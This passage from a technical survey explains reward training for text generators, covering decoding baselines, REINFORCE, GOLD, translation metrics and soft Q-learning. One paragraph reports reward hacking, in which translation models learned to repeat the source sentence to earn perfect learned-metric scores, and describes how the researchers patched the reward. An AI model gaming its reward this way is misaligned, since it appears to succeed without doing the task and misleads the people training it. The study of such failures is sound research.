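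Abreu and colleagues found that this can work even when each expert knows only 1% of the facts. The experts mostly kept to what they knew, and with enough of them the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. This approach can overcome even a widespread misconception if the people who hold it write less about the subject than the people who know better.

The hardest test required the model to combine facts when no single expert knew all of them. One expert might know which country a person was born in and another might know that country's capital, and the question would ask for the capital of the person's birth country. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts like giving the most common answer of the right type. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote down the intermediate fact before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing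 down this fact turns the question into an easier kind of problem, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

### A fair baseline for reward training

If lowering the temperature can add 500 rating points, a reward-trained model that beats an imitator at temperature 1 has not shown much. The imitator may only have needed better decoding, meaning a better way of choosing its output from the probabilities it has learned. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, provide a good example with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, on the 500 problems in MATH500:

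| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Starting model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% |
| Starting model, low temperature | 69.0% |
| Starting model, power sampling | 74.8% |
| After RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% |

Lowering the sampling temperature, without RL, gives two-thirds of the 29 percentage points that RL seems to add. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, reduces the difference to 4 points.

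Power sampling raises the probability of each whole output to a power, here the fourth, whereas a low temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately. The two methods can favour different outputs. Suppose a model writes "ab" 40% of the time, "ba" 30% and "bb" 30%. At temperature 0 it starts with "b", because 60% of its outputs do, and so produces "ba" or "bb", each with a probability of only 30%. Power sampling favours "ab", the most probable output. Exact power sampling would require a sum over every possible output, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting the answer from a random point onwards and tending to keep the more probable version. On MATH500 this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

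Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that such methods work mainly because they pick out probable answers, not because they sample from the intended distribution. They tested a faster variant of power sampling on Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family. The faster variant scored 70.6%, while a simpler procedure that generates 16 answers in parallel and periodically keeps the most probable ones scored 70.0%. Low temperature alone raised the score from 39.0% to 63.1%, but it added only about 2 points for the version already trained to follow instructions.

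Even the ordinary baseline is uncertain. Talwar and colleagues measured 39.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, while Karan and Du measured 49.8% for the same model on the same problems. The difference may be partly because Talwar and colleagues allowed answers only half as long. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on RL for language models and found that most understated the starting model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly.

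Temperature 1 also has no special status for a real model, because no real model imitates its training data perfectly. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that text from OLMo, an open language model, is less varied than its training data until the temperature reaches about 1.9, and by then the text is lower in quality than the data. It is better to choose a temperature that suits each model. Yue and colleagues used 0.6 for both their starting models and their RL models, because the starting models got worse above 1 while the RL models hardly changed.

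The most extreme setting may not be the best. Every extra token multiplies an output's probability by a number no greater than 1, so the most probable outputs tend to be short. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) used RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the outputs its starting version assigned the highest probability. Its MATH500 score rose from 58.3% to 63.5%, then fell to 19.6% as training continued. When they rewarded correct answers instead, the model reached about 67% and stayed there. Beam search, used for the imitation baseline in the entailment experiment described later, also favours short outputs.

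On difficult problems, better decoding recovers much less of the gain from RL. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model, on the AIME mathematics competition. At temperature 0 it solved 16.7% of the 2024 problems and 13.3% of the 2025 problems, compared with 23.1% and 22.9% after RL. Power sampling was no better overall than temperature 0, and in a larger test it raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%. Mittal and colleagues found that power sampling and beam search did worse than ordinary sampling on hard competition problems. Reward training can reinforce a correct answer that appears in only a few samples, which a vote among those samples would miss.

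## Machine translation trained on its quality score: policy gradients and small gains

The first sustained attempt to train text generators on a task score began in machine translation around 2015. Researchers in the field already judged their systems with an automatic score called BLEU. BLEU calculates the share of a translation's words that also appear in a human reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It then lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference. Researchers usually report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

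Maximum likelihood training takes no account of BLEU. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) notes that maximum likelihood, unlike a reward based on BLEU, does not rank one incorrect translation above another, because the model never sees incorrect translations in training.

But such a reward cannot show that a model translates better than its references; that takes human judges. A reference compared with itself scores 100, even if it is a bad translation. In the 70/30 example, a reward for matching a randomly chosen reference would favour the majority answer, right or wrong. Training on BLEU can therefore produce a better translator than imitation does, but the translator follows the references where they are consistently wrong.

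### The policy gradient

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, in small steps. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, gives the direction of change that raises it fastest. For an input x, the quantity to raise is

average reward = sum of p(y | x) × r(y), over all possible outputs y

The reward of a particular output does not depend on the parameters, so only p has a gradient:

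∇(average reward) = sum of r(y) × ∇p(y | x), over all possible outputs y

This sum has far too many terms to compute. However, the gradient of log p is ∇p divided by p, so we can replace ∇p with p × ∇log p. That turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs:

∇(average reward) = average of r(y) × ∇log p(y | x), over outputs y that the model generates

An average can be estimated from a few samples, or even one. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses this estimate, and methods built on it are called policy gradient methods. Imitation follows the average of ∇log p(y | x) over the references, so REINFORCE in effect imitates the model's own outputs, each in proportion to its reward. It needs only the reward's value, not its gradient, so it can train on BLEU, which jumps when a word changes and therefore has no useful gradient.

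### Why a baseline helps

BLEU is never negative, so plain REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every translation it samples, including the poor ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average of recent rewards, so that only better-than-usual translations get a push upwards. As Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, show, this does not change the gradient on average, provided that b does not depend on the sampled output:

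average of b × ∇log p(y | x) = b × sum of ∇p(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose a model has three ways to translate a sentence, and training adjusts their three logits directly. The gradient of log p for a sampled translation is then 1 minus its probability for its own logit, and minus the other translation's probability for each of the others. The model samples A once and B once, and the update averages the two:

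| Translation | Probability | Reward | Logit change, no baseline | Logit change, baseline 0.4 | Average over many samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.018 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.051 |
| C (not sampled) | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.033 |

Without a baseline, the update favours B, the worst of the three, because B happened to make up half of the samples instead of 30%. With the baseline, A gains and B loses. Both versions approach the last column over many samples, but here the baseline cuts the variance of a one-sample update by about 85%.

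Neither version raises the probability of C, the best translation, because the model did not sample it. A baseline makes better use of the samples but cannot add translations the model did not sample.

### MIXER and self-critical training

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, could never get REINFORCE to converge from a random start, because an untrained model produces gibberish that gets no reward. They describe the difference imitation makes using perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an untrained model has a perplexity near 10,000, while a model trained well by imitation had a perplexity of 50 on one of their datasets.

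Their method, MIXER, begins with the imitator and hands over the writing gradually:

1. Train on the references with log loss.
2. Keep the log loss for all but the last two or three words of each sentence. The model writes those words itself, and REINFORCE adjusts them using the score of the finished sentence.
3. Lengthen the model's part by another two or three words and train again, until the model writes the whole sentence.

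The baseline comes from a small additional predictor, which estimates the reward from the model's internal state. Ranzato and colleagues tried MIXER on German–English subtitles of TED talks, on Gigaword headlines and on image captions. ROUGE-2, the headline score, is the share of the reference's word pairs that appear in the output. In every case the model picked its most probable word at each step:

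| Training | Translation (BLEU) | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 17.74 | 13.01 | 27.8 |
| Log loss, with some of the model's own words as context | 20.12 | 12.18 | 28.16 |
| MIXER | 20.73 | 16.22 | 29.16 |

The middle row shows a simpler remedy for exposure bias, in which the model sometimes continues from its own words but is still trained to predict the next word of the reference. It achieves four-fifths of MIXER's gain on translation, so most of that gain may not come from using BLEU as a reward. On headlines, the simpler method does worse than ordinary log loss, and MIXER's gain is harder to explain without the reward.

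Rennie and colleagues, then at IBM, found a simpler baseline. For each image, their method, self-critical training, scores one caption that the model samples at random and one that it produces greedily, by always choosing the most probable word. The greedy caption's score is the baseline, so a sample becomes more probable only if it scores higher than what the model would write in use. There is no separate predictor to train. They found that this baseline generally gave gradients with lower variance than a learned baseline did, except at the very start, when most samples scored far below the greedy caption.

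They worked on captions instead of translations, but the scores are of the same kind. CIDEr, for example, measures word overlap with several human captions and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Training one model on different scores produced these results:

| Reward | CIDEr | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (log loss) | 90.9 | 28.6 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr | 106.3 | 31.9 | 25.5 |
| BLEU | 94.4 | 33.2 | 24.6 |
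| METEOR | 80.5 | 25.3 | 25.9 |

Each score rises most when it is the reward. Training on CIDEr also raises METEOR and BLEU, but training on METEOR produces captions that score below the imitator's on both CIDEr and BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues saw the same thing with headlines, where a model trained on ROUGE got a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the imitator and 9.32 for a model trained on BLEU. Although all these metrics compare the output with the same human text, raising one can lower another, so a higher score on the metric used in training is weak evidence of better text.

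### Google's human raters

Google tested whether people would notice the improvement. It trained English–French models on 36 million sentence pairs for about six days on 96 graphics processors, then spent about three more days on reward training. BLEU was designed for whole collections of text and works poorly on single sentences, so Google used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts the runs of one to four tokens that the translation shares with the reference, divides that count separately by the total number of runs in each, and takes the smaller result. Google subtracted the mean reward of 15 samples as a baseline and kept a small log-loss term to stabilise training.

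For a single model, reward training raised English–French BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92. English–German slipped from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had gained about 0.4 points on the data used for tuning. Google then combined eight English–French models, and people fluent in both languages rated the translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6:

| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
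| Eight imitators combined | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| The same after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human references | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81, but the rating did not rise. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* suggests that the sample may have been too small, the BLEU gain may have been too small, or BLEU may differ from what people value. The first two explanations are plausible. Between the phrase-based system and the models trained only by imitation, the rating rose by about 0.18 for each BLEU point, so a BLEU gain of 0.81 would be expected to raise it by only about 0.14. Google still left reward training out of its experiments on the much larger data behind its own service, because it was unclear whether the training improved translation or just BLEU.

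Better decoding also produced part of the BLEU gain without reward training. On the tuning data, a model trained only by imitation scored 30.3 with plain beam search. Adjusting the search to stop favouring short translations and to cover the whole source sentence raised this to 31.4. The reward-trained model scored 32.0 with plain search and 32.2 with the adjustments. Reward training therefore raised the score by 1.7 points with plain search, but only 0.8 with the adjusted search. Low temperatures similarly accounted for part of the apparent gain from RL in the last section.

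Other groups had mixed results. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, described reward training as unstable, especially with deep models and large datasets, but set a record for Chinese–English by combining it with extra text in each language. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), concluded that reward training had helped in isolated experiments but rarely improved on stronger baselines.

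### A constant reward that worked as well

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that the reward caused even the small gains. They trained a German–English translator using REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

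A constant reward carries no information about translation, but it still changes the model. Each update makes the sampled token more probable, and that token was usually probable already. In theory this cancels out, because the rare samples of unlikely tokens cause larger changes in the opposite direction. In practice the same context seldom comes up more than a few times in training, so most of those corrections never happen. The distribution becomes more peaked, much as it would if the temperature were lowered. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their translator, the average entropy of the next token, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

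They also simulated how easily REINFORCE could promote a correct token that the model had ranked low. The simulation was a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. The correct token received a reward of 2, the ten tokens that started out most probable received 1, and the rest received 0. After 100,000 updates, the correct token had become the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved even after a million updates. In the real translation model, about half of the correct tokens that were not already in first place ranked fourth or lower, so REINFORCE would probably not fix those errors.

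Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the earlier experiments had given the reward little to teach. They compared two cases, both with German–English TED talks as the target. In one, the model had already learned from the same TED data. In the other, it had learned from a different collection of text, so the talks were unfamiliar:

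| Training on TED talks | BLEU, familiar data | BLEU, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, BLEU reward | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Log loss on the references | – | 29.38 |

Minimum risk training, a related method, compares several samples for each sentence (five here) and shifts probability from the worse ones to the better ones. Choshen and colleagues had proved that it does not strictly maximise the average reward, but it outperformed the other reward methods in both columns.

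On unfamiliar data, the informative reward raised scores by up to 6.7 points, while the constant reward did not improve them. The constant reward sharpened the distribution more than any other method in that test, so this peakiness cannot explain the gains. The average-reward baseline is also evidence against that explanation, because subtracting the average from a constant reward leaves zero and the model stops changing. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that correct tokens could rise from the lowest ranks, particularly when training sampled at a higher temperature.

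They seem to have the better of the argument about whether rewards matter. Choshen and colleagues were right that the gains are small when the model has already learned from the same data, and the largest in-domain gain in the reply was about half a point. The table's last row is also awkward for reward training. Imitating the TED references gave a higher score than any method that used those references only to compute a reward, so someone who has good references should probably start by imitating them. Rewards are more useful when people can score translations but nobody has written any to copy. (The sharpening dispute returned with mathematics, and so did the uninformative rewards, as later sections describe.)

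### GOLD: learning only from the references

In response to these disappointing results, Pang and He dropped sampling, which may be the difficult part, and trained on the references alone. They called their method GOLD, for "generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations".

The policy gradient is an average over the model's outputs, but people wrote the references. A standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each example by its probability under the model divided by its probability under whatever produced it. Nobody knows how probable each reference was for the people who wrote it, so Pang and He treat all references as equally likely, and the denominator drops out. They also weight each token by its own probability instead of multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens so far, which had made training slow and erratic. This gives a biased estimate of the policy gradient,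 but one that looks much like ordinary imitation:

likelihood gradient = sum of ∇log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

GOLD gradient = sum of p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) × Qₜ × ∇log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Both sums run over the tokens of the references. Qₜ is the reward for the current token and the next few. In the version that did best on question generation, the reward for a token is the probability a frozen copy of the original imitator assigns to it. A reference token therefore counts for more if the current model already gives it a high probability, and if the imitator gives high probabilities to it and the next few tokens.

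If the model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.15 and another word in the same headline 0.9, GOLD weights the first by 0.15 and the second by 0.9, before the rewards widen the gap. Loss truncation would have to keep or drop the entire headline. Since p × ∇log p equals ∇p, GOLD with a constant Q raises the average probability of the reference tokens instead of their average log probability. This is the alternative to log loss mentioned in the section on headlines.

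Pang and He tested GOLD on writing a question about a given passage, as well as on summaries and translation:

| Task and model | BLEU, log loss | BLEU, GOLD | Perplexity, log loss | Perplexity, GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, standard model | 14.23 | 16.10 | 29.25 | 158.45 |
| Questions, pretrained model (BART) | 20.68 | 21.98 | 5.96 | 7.67 |
| German–English translation | 34.64 | 35.45 | 5.31 | 6.90 |

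In the first row, BLEU rises by 1.87 points, but the model becomes much worse at predicting human questions. Its perplexity rises from 29 to 158, which makes a typical ten-token reference about 20 million times less probable. Under GOLD, most tokens have a loss near zero, but a minority have a very high loss. The model no longer fits the references that are hard to predict, so it gains precision but loses recall.

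On-policy training did much less for the same imitation-trained model. REINFORCE raised the question score only to 14.55, even though it optimised BLEU directly and GOLD did not. Adding REINFORCE after GOLD gave 16.38. Better decoding would not have closed the gap between the imitation-trained model and GOLD. When both models picked the most probable word each time, GOLD led by 16.06 to 14.13 on the development data. When they sampled from their 20 most probable words, the imitation-trained model dropped to 10.08 and GOLD only to 15.38.

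GOLD also did better on longer outputs. People's ratings of the imitation-trained model's questions fell sharply when the questions were longer than about 14 words, while ratings of GOLD's stayed fairly steady. Given a passage about a plan to digitise a collection, the imitation-trained model produced a question about a project "that was not digitize to digitize".

Crowd workers compared 200 pairs of outputs from the BART models on each of three tasks. For generated questions, GOLD won 76 comparisons (38%) and lost 57 (28.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. Its lead was clearer on two sets of news summaries, where it won 37.5% and lost 24.5% on one, and won 35% and lost 21.5% on the other. But the workers judged which summary was closer in meaning to the reference, without seeing the article, so these comparisons, like BLEU, could not show that a summary was better than its reference.

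Everything in GOLD's gradient comes from the references or from a model trained on them. GOLD can give less weight to an unusual reference but, like loss truncation, it cannot recognise a common mistake, which gets a high weight and a high reward. Guo and colleagues warn more generally that purely off-policy training can be highly sensitive to data quality. Their soft Q-learning method, covered in the next section, adds an outside reward and the model's own samples.

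### Translation rewards in 2025 and 2026

Reward training is now an ordinary part of building translation models, helped by stronger starting models and better ways to score translations. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict how professional translators would rate a translation. Some of these networks need only the source sentence and the translation, so a model's output can score higher than the reference, which is impossible with BLEU.

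*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) used a reward that combined a quality metric with a format check. It reports that its 7-billion-parameter models matched advanced proprietary ones, and attributes the gains mainly to RL itself rather than to the reasoning the models wrote before translating. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) still used the older recipe, training models for legal translation with ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

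Google has also returned to the method. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes how the company adapted Gemma 3, its open language model, in two stages. The team first trained the model to imitate human translations and machine translations, using a learned metric, MetricX, to select each machine translation from 128 candidates. They then applied RL with five rewards: MetricX, a model that marks specific errors, ChrF, a judge of whether the text sounds native, and a general reward model. Two of these score individual stretches of text, so the training can penalise the faulty words instead of giving the whole sentence a single score.

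This time human judges did see an improvement. Professional translators marked the errors in translations for ten language pairs, and the largest model made fewer or less serious errors than Gemma 3 in seven of them. For English to Marathi, the error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1. Scores for the two pairs with German as the target were about the same. Japanese to English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names. Google did not report human scores for the model between the two training stages, so RL may account for only part of the improvement. Because the comparison was with Gemma 3, we also can't tell whether the translations were better than the ones used in training.

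Learned metrics can also give bad translations high scores, which training can then reinforce. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained models on sentences in one language with no reference translations, using MetricX as the reward. For some language pairs, the model learned to repeat the source sentence, which the metric scored as perfect. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task. In one example with Chinese as the target language, a Korean translation scored −2.36 on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), and an English paraphrase of the English source scored −3.08.

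Liu and colleagues fixed the reward in stages. They added a score for how well the translation's words line up with the source's, which penalises omissions and additions. That score did not depend on which language the words were in, so they gave −25 to any output in the wrong language. Models could still include source words in an otherwise correct translation, so they used another program to find and mask those words before scoring. *PEGRL* (2026), another translation method, similarly gives a reward of −1 to any output that repeats itself excessively or fails to stop.

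Liu and colleagues used the patched reward to train a version of LLaMAX, an open multilingual model, that outperformed the original by a large margin across 1,414 language directions. They tested it with MetricX and also with other learned metrics, BLEU and human raters. On the learned metrics, they gave outputs in the wrong language the minimum score, because such outputs would otherwise have scored well.

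## Soft Q-learning: training a text generator from flawed examples and a reward

GOLD learns only from references, and REINFORCE learns only from the model's own samples. Guo and colleagues wanted a method that could use both, for tasks where a program can score text but good examples are scarce. The method also had to work on a randomly initialized model, where REINFORCE fails. Their algorithm, published in 2022, is based on Q-learning, a branch of RL in which a network learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to, and those predictions determine the policy.

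### Q-values, and why ordinary Q-learning struggles with text

The Q-value of a token is the total reward the model can expect if it writes that token next and then carries on with its policy. Let s be the text so far, a the next token, s′ the text with a added, and r the reward for a, which is zero until the last token. Under the best possible policy,

Q*(s, a) = r + the highest Q*(s′, a′), over all tokens a′ that could come next

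In words, a token is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the best token that can follow it. Ordinary Q-learning trains a network to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of this equation. The equation holds for bad tokens as well as good ones, so the training text can come from any source.

Guo and colleagues describe three difficulties with this. The right-hand side contains the network's own estimates, so the target changes as the network learns. Computing the target with a slow-moving copy of the network is the usual remedy, and it steadies the target somewhat. Each update also changes the Q-value of only one token, the one in the training text, out of a vocabulary of 10,000 or more. And because the reward comes only at the end, the target for every earlier token consists entirely of estimates. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) point out in *ShiQ* that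 information about the reward therefore spreads slowly. The first update teaches the network about the last token, and each later update reaches one token further back, so the reward takes 20 updates to reach the start of a 20-token text.

### Reading logits as Q-values

Soft Q-learning, which came from robotics, adds the entropy of the next-token distribution to the reward at every step. The model therefore earns something for staying unpredictable. Suppose we know the Q-values in state s and want the best probabilities p(a). The quantity to maximise is

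sum of p(a) × [Q(s, a) − log p(a)], over all tokens a

The second term adds up to the entropy. Now define

V(s) = log of the sum of exp Q(s, a), over all tokens a

The numbers exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)) add up to 1, and they are the softmax of the Q-values. A line of algebra shows that the quantity to maximise equals V(s) minus the KL divergence between p and this softmax. The divergence is lowest when the two match, so the best policy is

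p*(a | s) = exp(Q*(s, a) − V*(s))

V*(s) is then the value of being in state s, and the Q-value of a token becomes Q*(s, a) = r + V*(s′).

A language model turns logits into probabilities with this formula. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q-values, which lets them train an ordinary language model without adding any parts.

Under the optimal policy, the probability of a whole text is proportional to exp(R), where R is its final reward. In the 70/30 example, a reward of 1 for the right answer gives q = 73%, and a reward of 5 gives 99.3%, regardless of the proportion of references that are right. But the entropy term spreads probability over all possible texts. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, so a single good one would need a reward about 108 higher than the others to be as probable as all of them combined. Rewarding fluency too helps because gibberish then scores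 far below real sentences. Guo and colleagues do this with a score from another language model.

### Path consistency

Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy and replacing Q* with r + V*(s′) gives

V*(s) − V*(s′) = r − log p*(a | s)

This condition is called path consistency, and Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) built a training method on it in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also proved the converse, that a policy and a set of state values are optimal if they satisfy the condition for every state and action. The method doesn't require knowing how likely the writer of a training text was to produce it, which GOLD had to estimate.

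The single-step loss of Guo and colleagues is half the squared violation of the condition:

½ × [r + V̄(s′) − V̄(s) − log p(a | s)]²

The bars mark values from the slow-moving copy, which training treats as fixed. Only log p changes, but it depends on every logit through the softmax, so each update adjusts the Q-values of the whole vocabulary.

This loss still relies on an estimate, V̄(s′), for every token but the last. To avoid that, write out the condition for each token from position t to the end, T:

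V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₊₁) = 0 − log p*(aₜ | sₜ)

V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ₊₂) = 0 − log p*(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁)

…

V*(s_T) − 0 = R − log p*(a_T | s_T)

Adding these up cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is V*(sₜ) = R minus the sum of the log probabilities, and the multi-step loss is

½ × [R − V̄(sₜ) − sum of log p(aₗ | sₗ), over tokens l from t to T]²

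The final reward now appears directly in the loss for every token. Nachum and colleagues explain that ordinary Q-learning has no sound equivalent of this loss, because its equation holds only if the best token always comes next, so it does not fit the rewards that follow a poor token.

Guo and colleagues train on both losses together. In their entailment experiment, a model trained on the single-step loss alone wrote one token and stopped.

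### An example with two tokens

Suppose that the vocabulary contains only A and B, and every text is two tokens long:

| Text | Reward | exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | 7.39 | 53% |
| AB | 0 | 1.00 | 7% |
| BA | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |
| BB | 1 | 2.72 | 20% |

The third column adds up to 13.83, so V* at the start is log 13.83, or 2.63. After an A it is log 8.39, or 2.13. The optimal model begins with A 61% of the time (log probability −0.50) and follows it with B 12% of the time (−2.13). Even AB, the worst text, satisfies the multi-step condition, since 0 + 0.50 + 2.13 = 2.63.

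Now take a model that has the right logits for the first token but has learned from flawed data to follow A with B. After an A, its logits are 0 for A and 2 for B. V̄ is again 2.13, and for the last token both losses move log p towards R − V̄:

| Token after A | Reward | Probability now | Target | Soft Q-learning | Likelihood training on this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12% | 88% | raises it | raises it |
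| B | 0 | 88% | 12% | lowers it | raises it |

For the first token of AB, the bracket in the multi-step loss is 0 − 2.63 + 0.50 + 0.13 = −2, so training also makes the opening A less probable, although it was a good start. For AA, the bracket is +2, so training makes the opening A more probable. The single-step loss doesn't change the probability of the opening A in either case, because the estimate of V after an A happens to be correct. The multi-step loss passes the reward to earlier tokens quickly, but it assigns credit or blame for the result to every token, as REINFORCE does. Once the later estimates are good, the single-step loss better distinguishes good tokens from bad ones, which is one reason to combine the two losses.

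### What a bad example teaches

Soft Q-learning follows the same gradient as likelihood training, ∇log p, but multiplies it by the bracketed term in its loss, which can be negative. Guo and colleagues describe the target as an estimate of the token's advantage, Q − V, which measures how much better the token is than the state it starts from. Training moves the token's log probability to this target and no further. The model can therefore learn what to avoid from a low-reward example, whereas imitation would train it to copy the example and filtering would discard it. Training can also make a good text less probable if the model already writes it more often than its reward justifies.

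REINFORCE with a baseline also makes poor samples less probable, but it lacks soft Q-learning's −log p term. Because of that term, a model that is optimal under a constant reward writes every possible text equally often, whereas a constant reward sharpened the output distribution of Choshen and colleagues' translator.

### Mixing dataset text with the model's own samples

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

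1. Draw a batch of texts from the dataset, and have the current model generate another batch.
2. Score all of them with the reward.
3. Compute both losses on both batches and update the model.
4. Move the slow copy a small way towards the updated model.

The dataset gives an untrained model fluent text that it would never produce by chance. The samples show what the model currently writes, including mistakes and good outputs that no person wrote. For some tasks, Guo and colleagues found it better to start with dataset text alone and add samples later.

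One of their experiments tests how much the samples contribute. The task was to write a short prompt that would make a small, frozen GPT-2 model continue a sentence on a chosen topic, such as religion or computers. No good prompts were available to imitate, so the dataset was noisy text assembled from keywords and paraphrases. A classifier judged whether the continuations were on topic:

| Training of the prompt writer | 5-token prompts | 10 tokens | 15 tokens |
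|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the noisy text | 32.7% | – | – |
| Soft Q-learning, dataset only | 44.5% | – | – |
| Soft Q-learning, dataset and samples | 60.8% | 70.6% | 74.6% |
| Log loss, then policy gradient added | 64.3% | 65.4% | 71.7% |

With the same noisy text, adding a reward raised accuracy by 12 points, and adding the model's own samples raised it by another 16. The advantage over policy gradients is less clear, because soft Q-learning did worse with the shortest prompts and better with the longer ones, and each figure is based on only seven prompts, one per topic. Some of the successful prompts were hardly language, such as the one for computers, which was "macintosh" with its ending repeated several times.

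### The trouble with pretrained models

Guo and colleagues name two limitations. Like all RL, the method depends on the reward being right. In preliminary experiments, they also found it hard to apply to a model already trained by maximum likelihood, and they suspect a mismatch between the two objectives. This second limitation is serious because developers now begin almost all reward training with a large pretrained model. The models in the paper were tiny, with three layers and a hidden size of 64, and started from random weights.

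In the two-token example, adding 5 to both logits after an A leaves the probabilities unchanged, so likelihood training does not determine the logits' overall level. But the shift raises V̄ from 2.13 to 7.13, which lowers the target for the better token, A, from 88% to 0.6%. Training then pushes A's probability down from 12% when it should push it up. The loss cannot correct the level directly, because its gradient passes only through log p, which doesn't change when all the logits in a state move together.

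In *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, Hao, Liu and Mou (2022) also read a pretrained model's logits as Q-values, but use them to derive an implied reward for each token. The logits' arbitrary levels don't cause problems here because they cancel over a complete text, except for a constant that acts as a baseline. They do cause problems when the reward comes from outside and the logits have to match its scale.

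### Keeping the values separate

One solution is to keep the pretrained logits and learn Q and V in a second network. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called ILQL. During generation, ILQL adds a multiple of Q − V to each token's logit from a model trained by ordinary imitation. It learns entirely from a fixed dataset. It fits V to the Q-values of tokens that people wrote and penalises V more for being too low than too high, so V approaches the value of the best token in the data instead of the average one.

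The difference matters when a good text begins like many bad ones. In an illustration by Snell and colleagues, most positive film reviews begin "The movie was" and most negative ones begin "The movie wasn't", but the best reviews also begin "The movie wasn't". A method that averages over the data will avoid that opening, while one that looks for the best continuation can choose it.

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on a game in which the model asks questions about a hidden image. The model loses 1 point for each turn in which the image remains unidentifiable and 2 points whenever the other speaker answers "yes" or "no". The human dialogues were full of yes-or-no questions. Imitating all the dialogues gave an average score of −10.85, imitating only the best gave −7.48, and ILQL gave −5.57. ILQL took about twice as long to train, and it uses three networks during training and two afterward.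 They warn that it may not work if the dataset is very poor.

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, objected that the layers that predict values start from random weights, which wastes much of what the model learned in pretraining. They instead changed the imitation loss, weighting each token in the dataset by its estimated value, between 0 and 1, and spreading the remaining weight over the rest of the vocabulary. The trained probabilities then serve as cautious estimates of the Q-values, with no new layers. On Twenty Questions, where the model loses a point for every question except a correct guess, the average score was −13.1, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for imitation. ILQL scored very slightly higher on the word game Wordle, for which Hong and colleagues did not use pretrained weights. Their method still needs a separate model trained by imitation when it generates text.

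### Measuring changes from the starting model

Work since 2025 has returned to a single model whose logits are the Q-values, but it replaces the entropy term with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p₀ is a text's probability under the starting model, R is its reward and β is the size of the penalty, the text's optimal probability is proportional to p₀ × exp(R/β). Gibberish is no longer a problem, because the starting model gives it almost no probability.

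Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use one squared error for the whole text:

[R/β − V(s₁) − sum of log(p(aₜ | sₜ)/p₀(aₜ | sₜ)), over all tokens t]²

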